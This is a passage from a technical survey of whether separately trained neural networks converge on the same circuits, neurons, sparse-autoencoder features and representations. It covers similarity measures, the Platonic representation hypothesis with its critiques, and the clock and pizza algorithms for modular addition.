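Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two language models to have "the same" circuit. He takes his approach from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells in different animals by their function, connections, gene use and timing of activity. He proposes five standards for matching circuits across networks and notes that, according to earlier studies, induction heads meet four of them. He then tests the simpler previous-token heads himself, measuring their position and timing.

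| Standard | Two parts match if they | Induction heads in earlier studies | Previous-token heads in Trott's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the same job | Match across models of various sizes | Not tested |
| Position | Are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Similar relative depth | Vary between seeds and sizes |
| Timing | Appear at a similar point in training | Similar | Very similar |
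| Relation to other parts | Interact with other parts in the same way | Match by definition | Not tested |
| Location in weight space | Have weights in the same region or geometric arrangement | No evidence given | Not tested |

For this test Trott used Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. He took nine seeds each of four sizes, with 14 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million weights. He gave each network sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For every head he calculated the average weight that a token gave to the one before it:

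R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i,j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. A head that always attended only to the preceding token would score 1.

The highest score in each network began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks placed the rise between steps 512 and 2,000 and accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Larger networks started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached higher scores. Over the course of training, the scores of networks of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. The common starting point is better evidence of convergence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate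 strongly.

The heads' positions varied much more than the timing of their formation. In the 14-million-weight networks, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and positions varied even more between networks of different sizes. The results for position also changed when Trott used another measure of attention to the preceding token, but the results for timing did not. A head's number within its layer doesn't matter here, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour.

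Trott's main caveat is that he measured only where the heads attended. He did not test whether the networks used the information, for instance by disabling a head and checking whether predictions got worse. A head could attend to the preceding token yet contribute little to the output. So his experiment shows that an attention pattern recurs on a regular schedule, but not that the 36 networks contain the same working circuit.

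*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how the smallest Pythia networks handle words with more than one meaning. Networks with different seeds improved at this on much the same schedule, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. The networks had seen the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights could have caused the difference.

Variation like this matters when researchers use a network to learn about its subject. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a circuit in a model trained on disease data. The circuit might reveal something about the disease, or it might be an accident of one seed, and researchers can find out by retraining the model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes most research for still treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, although in Trott's networks the answer for timing was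 the opposite of the answer for position.

### Neurons that recur in language models

Single neurons recur much less often in language models than in the first layers of image classifiers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each trained with a different random seed. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose responses were most similar over 100 million tokens of text.

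The larger of the two versions they studied has 98,304 neurons, and the best match among so many candidates could be fairly good by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other networks by an approximately random rotation. This keeps the layer's information but spreads it over different combinations of neurons. They defined a neuron's excess correlation as

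the average, over the four other networks, of (best correlation − best correlation after mixing).

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) qualified. The proportion was almost the same in the 160-million-parameter Pythia network (1.26%) and higher in the smaller version of GPT-2 (4.16%).

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to one particular word. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to plurals, to places in Canada, or when the previous token contained a comma.

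Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons by their effect on the output, and found the networks much more alike by this measure. In all five seeds of the larger GPT-2, neurons that made a related set of tokens, such as years, more likely became increasingly common after about the halfway point. At the very end, they were outnumbered by neurons that made such a set less likely. The same kinds of neurons therefore appeared at similar depths in each network, even though few individual neurons matched one to one.

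In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of the smaller GPT-2 through training. The proportion of universal neurons grew from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These estimates depend heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At step 300,000, the proportion was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues had already admitted that no threshold is correct in principle, so a figure such as "5% of neurons" means little without its threshold.

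When Nandan and colleagues switched off the universal neurons, the network's predictions changed substantially. They report that switching off all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, changed the predictions very little. This would be a very surprising result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

It is unclear whether separately trained networks have more or less in common as they get larger. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, from only three networks, that the proportion of universal neurons may fall with size. Trott cites some researchers who think that representations as a whole become more alike as models get larger and see more data. Both could be true, because two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. Either idea is difficult to test on the largest models because doing so requires several copies that differ only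 in random seed, which developers rarely release even for small models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons may be the wrong parts to compare. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They also found a layer that spread its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. This arrangement, which they called superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

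A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such features. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Suppose that one layer of a language model produces a list of 768 numbers, x, for each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list, perhaps 32,768 numbers, of which nearly all are zero. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each of these numbers and adds up the directions to reconstruct x:

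x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₃₂₇₆₈d₃₂₇₆₈ + b,

where the a's are the encoder's numbers, the d's are the directions and b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction accurate while only a few a's are active at once. Some autoencoders, called TopK, keep only the largest few. An older type, often called ReLU after its activation function, penalizes the sum of the a's. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers try to interpret by reading the passages where its number is not zero.

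Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found the curve detectors that researchers already knew, along with others that filled gaps in the range of angles.

Lan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several language models and, according to Nandan and colleagues, found that many of the features corresponded across models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared networks trained from different random seeds, using a toy two-layer transformer and the 70-million-weight version of Pythia. The feature directions disagreed when compared directly but matched after a rotation. This is plausible because a transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, and training does little to favor one set of axes for that list over another.

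A match after rotation can be weak evidence. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it cannot make two arbitrary sets of features coincide. But if both networks have the same number of features, and the features within each network are all perpendicular, some rotation will align the two sets whatever the features mean. The match is stronger evidence if the aligned features also respond to the same text.

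Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only their random seeds differ. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia network, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoders' weights and once using the decoders' directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and the pair's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

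Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were intelligible. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So an autoencoder can fail to learn a feature that another learns from the same network.

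Autoencoders of the older ReLU type agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller autoencoders of this type found over 90% of features in common. Longer training increased agreement, but adding more features reduced it. This reduction is evidence against the idea that autoencoders disagree merely because each has room for only some of the network's features, since more room should increase the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features that the network "truly" uses.

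### Separating differences between models from differences between instruments

Paulo and Belrose's result is not evidence against universality. They studied one network at a time, so the disagreement they found came entirely from the autoencoders. A rotation cannot explain it either, because both autoencoders received the same activations on the same axes.

Two autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features, so a mismatch between networks doesn't necessarily mean that the networks differ. Suppose researchers train one autoencoder on each of two networks and find that 40% of the features match. If two autoencoders trained on a single network agree on only 42%, nearly all of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. A fair test would train at least two on each network and compare the agreement between networks with the agreement within each one. If the figures were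 10% between networks and 42% within each, the networks themselves would probably differ.

The tools used to find features can also create agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from the autoencoders' developers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good match probably depended partly on this.

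Neuron comparisons do not have this problem, since researchers read a neuron's activity directly and get the same numbers each time. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 99% of neurons in the larger GPT-2 have no close counterpart, so the networks do differ, at least in how they divide information among neurons. They may still hold the same information, as the first two layers of Li and colleagues' classifiers seem to.

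Two networks can represent the same thing but divide it differently into neurons or autoencoder features, as curve detectors illustrate. One network might have eight curve detectors centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and another might have eight centred on 22.5°, 67.5° and so on. No detector would then have an exact counterpart in the other network, although both networks represent the same circle of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the curve neurons and sparse autoencoder features in InceptionV1 are both fragments of one continuous structure of this kind. In that paper, a different type of autoencoder, whose features are small groups of directions instead of single directions, captured the whole circle in one group.

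This could explain some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, because two autoencoders might divide the same continuous structure in different places. It is a weaker explanation for the Supreme Court citation feature, which looks like a separate category that only one autoencoder learned.

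## Measuring how similar two representations are

Researchers can compare whole representations instead of matching neurons or autoencoder features. They give two networks the same inputs, record all the activity in one layer of each, and look for a transformation that makes one record fit the other. The result depends on which transformations they allow. A measure is invariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if the transformation does not affect its score.

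### Five measures

Suppose two networks receive the same n inputs. Let X be the table of the first network's responses, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second network. Researchers first subtract each neuron's average response, so each column averages zero. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

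One-to-one matching pairs each neuron in X with a different neuron in Y:

match = maximum, over all pairings, of the average correlation between partners.

It ignores the order of the neurons. Because it uses correlation, it also ignores how strongly each neuron responds overall.

Procrustes distance allows any rotation or reflection Q:

d = minimum, over all Q, of ‖XQ − Y‖.

Researchers often scale both tables to size 1 beforehand, so that overall size doesn't count either.

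Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. Let K(i,j) be the similarity of inputs i and j in the first network, calculated by multiplying their responses neuron by neuron and adding up the products. Let L(i,j) be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = Σ K(i,j)L(i,j) ÷ √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²),

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. Rotating a representation leaves every K(i,j) as it was, and enlarging it uniformly multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so CKA ignores both changes. Researchers have used it, for instance, to compare networks that learned the same tasks in opposite orders.

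Linear regression predicts each neuron in Y from a weighted sum of the neurons in X. With B standing for any table of weights,

R² = 1 − (minimum, over all B, of ‖XB − Y‖²) ÷ ‖Y‖².

This ignores every invertible linear change to X, including stretching and skewing. Canonical correlation analysis ignores such changes to X or Y. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly, repeats this with new sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

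Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the question of which inputs lie close together. For each input, it takes the k closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists:

score = average, over all inputs, of (number of shared neighbours) ÷ k.

It ignores any change that leaves the lists the same, even one that bends the representation.

### Four points

Suppose a layer has two neurons and responds to four inputs with the values (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). These points are the corners of a square. In a second network the same square is rotated by 45 degrees, and in a third it is stretched threefold along one axis, so the first two points are (3,0) and (−3,0).

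The first network's first neuron responds to the four inputs with 1, −1, 0 and 0. Its best match in the rotated network responds with 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, and the correlation between them is only 0.71. No other pair of neurons across the two networks has a higher correlation. CKA is still 1, because the rotation has not moved the points relative to one another.

The stretch has the opposite effect. Each neuron still correlates perfectly with its original, and linear regression only has to divide by three. But the similarities among the first two inputs are now nine times as large, so

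CKA = (4×9 + 4×1) ÷ √(8 × 328) = 40 ÷ 51.2 = 0.78.

The neighbours change too. The two closest points to (0,1) were originally (1,0) and (−1,0). After the stretch these are about 3.2 away, and (0,−1), at a distance of 2, is closer. The points (0,1) and (0,−1) each keep one of their two neighbours, which gives an overall score of 0.75. (Many studies first scale every input's responses to the same length, which would hide this particular stretch.)

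| Measure | Changes it ignores | After 45° rotation | After threefold stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correlation | Order and scale of individual neurons | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, tables scaled to size 1 (0 = identical) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.46 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression or canonical correlation | Any invertible linear change | 1 | 1 |
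| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | Any change that keeps the same neighbours | 1 | 0.75 |

A measure shows more convergence than another if it ignores every change the other ignores, and more besides. For example, linear regression fits at least as well as the best rotation on the same data, and usually better, because every rotation is also a linear change. One-to-one correlation and CKA each ignore something that the other counts, so neither is stricter overall.

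### Which changes should count?

Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so nearly everyone agrees that a measure should ignore the order of neurons. Researchers disagree more about other linear changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites the argument that a measure should ignore all invertible linear changes because the next layer could undo them without affecting the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed CKA for comparing representations, argues for ignoring rotation and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear change. One of its reasons is that gradient descent tends to learn faster along directions in which activity varies more, so stretching a representation along some directions affects training.

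*Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) repeats a proof that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same result for every representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. With 2,000 neurons and 1,000 images, for example, regression has enough adjustable weights to fit any pattern of responses perfectly, including random noise. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by fitting the weights on some images and testing them on others.

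In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared three kinds of mapping between representations in four convolutional image classifiers. They trained copies of each classifier from different starting weights, fitted a one-to-one matching, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map between corresponding layers, and measured how well the mapped responses correlated with the actual ones. As expected, the linear map always did best and one-to-one matching worst. But the linear map was only slightly better than the rotation, so these networks differed little in ways that stretching or skewing could correct. All three scores were highest in the early layers and declined with depth.

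One-to-one matching still scored higher than it would have if the choice of axes were arbitrary. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's responses and matched the neurons again. In one of the classifiers, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the rotation lowered the range of scores across layers from 0.20 to 0.72 to between 0.15 and 0.58. Individual neurons in separately trained convolutional networks therefore tend to align. Vision transformers showed no evidence of preferred axes.

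### Networks that match only after a rotation

The transformer result makes it easier to believe the claim in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that language models with different seeds match after a rotation. The paper's main test was whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one network would work on another. Reconstructions were scored by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activity, and negative for anything worse than that guess. When the autoencoders were applied to a network with a different seed, their scores were negative at every internal site tested. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activity, brought the scores within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieved on its own network.

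The fitted rotations between Pythia networks looked random. In 512 dimensions, the matrix of a random rotation differs from that of no rotation by about √(2 × 512) = 32, measured by the Frobenius norm. The fitted rotations matched this value to within 0.1%. Training had apparently given each network its own arbitrary set of axes.

Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with this. When the paper compared the autoencoders' decoder directions without any rotation, 98% had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches in Pythia had an average similarity above 0.9. If the activity had rotated at random, the directions should have rotated with it. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders all began training from the same random directions, as those in the Gemma 2 collection did. The paper is by a single independent researcher and covers only small networks.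 The failure to transfer without a rotation is more convincing than the decoder figures.

If networks differ mainly by a rotation, it should be possible to describe their activity in terms that a rotation cannot affect. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes a method that does this. It picks a set of shared examples, called anchors, and replaces each input's coordinates with its angles to the anchors:

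r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ)).

Rotating the whole representation turns x and the anchors together, so these numbers don't change. Maiorca and his co-authors used the method to join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence between whole representations. It proposes that networks differing in much more than their random seeds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name likens this data to the shadows of real objects that prisoners see in Plato's allegory of the cave.

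Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by mutual nearest neighbours. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than models that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each image, they checked whether the ten closest images corresponded to the ten captions closest to its own caption. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely.

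The highest scores were only about 0.16, so the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Random lists would share about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 meant strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

Their mathematical argument for convergence imagines a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one image and one text. Certain networks learn to make two images, a and b, similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

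similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

Since each event has one image and one text, two images occur together exactly as often as their texts do. A network trained on the images would therefore learn the same similarities as one trained on the texts. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that such gaps limit how far image and text models can converge, and found higher similarity scores with more detailed captions.

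The choice of measure mattered from the beginning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same kind. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models get higher scores by chance. First, CKA between two tables of unrelated random numbers is above zero, and it rises as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. The chance score for mutual k-nearest neighbours over n inputs is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have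 more chances of a lucky match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the images and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took a high value of the resulting scores, typically the 95th percentile, as the threshold t. The corrected score is

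(observed score − t) ÷ (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. Biologists use the same reasoning when they simulate random evolution along a family tree to interpret Stayton's measures.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction but only 0.45 after it. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell even further, to 0.39 from an original 0.89. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation remained about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a weaker version of the Platonic one, since two representations with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

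### How near is a neighbour?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Back into Plato's Cave* that these neighbours are not very similar to the original image. With only 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and some have little to do with the original. Two models might agree on them only because nothing more similar is available. With more images, the models might disagree, for example if a vision model picks a car in the same pose and a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

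Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection of images and captions from which the nearest neighbours are drawn. With k = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Comparisons between two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the drop was not just a side effect of having more candidates. When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%, the similarity between vision and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore have similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

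The trend with ability also depended on this scale. With a million pairs, it disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k covered the closest 1%. Even with the original 1,024 pairs, recent language models did not continue the trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although they partly did when it was measured by two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the missing trend to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46. On a dataset with long captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and still 0.59 after another model shortened those captions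 to a tenth of their length. Agreement didn't correlate significantly with performance on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic, which depends less on knowledge that pictures and text might share.

These results restore the trend for newer models but don't answer the objection about detail, because the main tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs. Herbst and colleagues do make the scores easier to interpret. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The separately trained vision and language models also scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text networks were trained together to match pictures with captions. A high neighbour score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two networks are good at matching pictures with text.

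### Shared relations and shared distances

The correction by Gröger and colleagues did not explain why mutual nearest neighbours and CKA give different results. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only which inputs are close, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could be responsible. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a new measure that covers the whole representation but does not compare the distances themselves. For each network, they joined all n inputs with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree. Each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion of links that the two trees share.

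They then made both this measure and mutual nearest neighbours sensitive to distance by giving each shared link or neighbour the weight

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| ÷ τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks after scaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is twice the other, w is 0.5 when τ is 1 and practically zero when τ is 0.01. Without the weights, both measures rose with the size of the models even after correction for chance. The trend flattened for both as τ became smaller. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, across the whole representation as well as locally, but much less on the distances.

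The local part of this conclusion is better supported than the global part. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated the local one. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established.

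### Same outputs, different representations

Two networks can give identical outputs and still have very different representations. In a layer of 100 neurons that vary independently and by the same amount, multiplying one neuron's activity by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights on that neuron by 1,000 leaves the outputs unchanged. CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is only about 0.1, although linear regression still gives a perfect score. A network can also represent something that its later layers ignore, such as the colour of the background behind a cat, and another network with the same outputs may not represent it at all.

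Such differences may go beyond a simple change of scale. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines that receive inputs, produce outputs and keep a hidden state. In one example, a two-state machine and a less efficient four-state machine both produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Merging pairs of states turns the second machine into the first. But Cifuentes proved that for some behaviours there are machines that no such mapping between states can relate, even approximately.

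Cifuentes showed that nearly identical behaviour does imply similar structure for machines that apply linear operations to a list of numbers, provided the list is as short as their behaviour allows. The difference in structure is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for machines whose next state is fully determined by the current state, the input and the output. These results offer some support for convergence if training finds such economical forms, but they don't prove that it does.

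For a 2019 comparison, researchers trained thousands of recurrent networks of several common designs on tasks from neuroscience. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The geometry of their representations, as measured by methods such as canonical correlation, often depended strongly on the design, but their computations appeared similar.

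The researchers then looked for fixed points, states that a network stays in once it reaches them. For example, a network that remembers whether a switch is on or off could have one fixed point for "on" and another for "off". The arrangement of the fixed points, the transitions between them and the network's behaviour near them often appeared to be the same in all designs. Two networks could therefore place their fixed points at different distances and angles but move between them in the same way. This kind of comparison ignores stretching and bending but can detect differences in overall form. For example, it can show whether a network that does modular addition arranges numbers as a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

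### High scores from different computations

Two networks with a high similarity score can still compute in different ways. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, and these may not be the ones that determine the output. Suppose that two networks each have a neuron that responds to four inputs with 3, −3, 0 and 0. Each also has a weaker neuron, which responds with 0, 0, 1 and −1 in one network and with 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71 in the other. The weaker neurons are uncorrelated, but CKA is 324 ÷ 328, or 0.99. If each network's output depends only on its weaker neuron, the two networks use different information about the inputs.

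Something similar happens in real networks. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with long captions, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. The agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images.

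Networks can also have similar representations because their inputs are strongly structured. Two photographs of the sea resemble each other before any network processes them, and many networks preserve that resemblance. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the eventual similarity between their image classifiers appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy stopped improving. They attribute most of it to the images and the networks' design rather than to the solutions the networks eventually learned. On images unlike those in training, the early layers remained closely aligned but the deeper layers diverged, so a similarity score for deeper layers may apply only to the kind of images used in the test.

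In *When neural network representations converge*, van Bree (2024) discusses an experiment by Chen and Bonner, who used the dimensions of activity in some vision networks to predict those in others. Untrained networks, which have random weights, also shared dimensions. These tended to predict human brain activity, though less well than the dimensions shared by trained networks. Since the untrained networks had not learned anything, some of the similarity must come from their design and inputs.

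Intervening in a network gives stronger evidence about its computation than a similarity score does. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found the direction in which a change in a model's internal activity most increases its tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, these directions mostly agreed between vision and language models. The paper then took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal activity for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model changed its report of what was in that part of the image, which shows that it can use a direction found in the first. But the two models may still work out which word to produce in different ways.

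## Modular addition: one algorithm or several

In 2023, researchers released two small networks that performed modular addition, as examples of two different algorithms. In 2025, another group downloaded both networks and concluded that they used the same algorithm. The two groups had compared different properties of the networks.

The task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, n = 12, so nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to n − 1, scores each possible answer c, and picks the one with the highest score. With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every one.

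### Numbers on circles

At the start of training each number is only a symbol, and nothing marks 6 as coming after 5. Training gives each number a list of coordinates, called its embedding. In many trained networks the embeddings lie on circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number a sits at the angle

θa = 360° × f × a ÷ n.

When n = 12 and f = 1, this is an ordinary clock face, with consecutive numbers 30° apart. When f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, and the order round the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. A network usually has several circles of different frequencies, each in its own pair of directions.

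On the ordinary clock face, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The "clock" algorithm adds these angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where the number 2 sits. A network that works with coordinates has to multiply to do this:

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa × cos θb − sin θa × sin θb.

For 5 and 9 this is (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, the cosine of 60°.

The "pizza" algorithm treats the two points as arrows from the centre and adds them. The arrow for 5 ends at (−0.87, 0.5) and the arrow for 9 at (0, −1), so their sum ends at (−0.87, −0.5). It has length 1 and points at 210°, half of 420°. The sum of two arrows of length 1 lies along the line midway between them and has length 2 × |cos((θa − θb)/2)|.

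Halving the angle is ambiguous because 60° and 420° are the same direction, but their halves, 30° and 210°, are opposite. Pairs of numbers with the same answer therefore fall on one line through the centre, some on each side. The twelve lines for the twelve answers divide the disc into opposite pairs of slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

| Inputs (n = 12, f = 1) | Correct answer | Clock: summed angle | Pizza: summed arrow |
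|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 2 | 60° | Length 1 at 210° |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 60° | Length 2 at 30° |
| 3 and 11 | 2 | 60° | Length 1 at 30° |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | Length 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | Length 0 |

To find the answer, the network has to treat both ends of a line alike, which it can do with absolute values. For an arrow at angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so it undoes the halving. At both 30° and 210°, it is 0.37, while cos 2t is 0.5. ReLU neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so networks can easily form absolute values from them without multiplying one input by the other.

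The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score:

clock: cos(θa + θb − θc)

pizza: |cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc).

For 5 and 9, the correct answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.5 with the pizza. The pizza fails completely when the inputs are opposite each other. The arrows for 1 and 7 cancel, as do those for 2 and 8, so both sums end at the centre even though the answers are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the arrows for nearly opposite numbers add up to one so short that small errors can outweigh it.

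Adding more frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. With n = 59, two numbers that differ by 29 are 177° apart at frequency 1, and their summed arrow has a length of only 0.05. At frequency 2 they are 6° apart and the length is almost 2. More frequencies also help the clock separate the correct answer from its neighbours. At frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.994. Adding a circle of frequency 17 changes the totals to 2 and 0.76.

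### Two published algorithms

Neel Nanda and colleagues first described the clock in a 2023 study of transformers that added modulo 113. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. According to Chughtai and colleagues, who built on this work, Nanda's team found the sines and cosines of the two input angles in the embeddings, and those of their sum in later neurons. The final scores followed the clock formula.

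Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that every token always received the same weight. A network with ordinary attention can multiply one input by another, because it computes the weights from the inputs and multiplies them by the information it copies. It can't do this when the weights are fixed. Both kinds learned circles, and Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell how each network used them.

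The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of a small change in a's embedding with the effect of the same change in b's. For a sample of inputs and answers, the researchers calculated the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each embedding and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the similarity is 1. With the clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. The average similarity was 0.99 in their example with fixed attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention.

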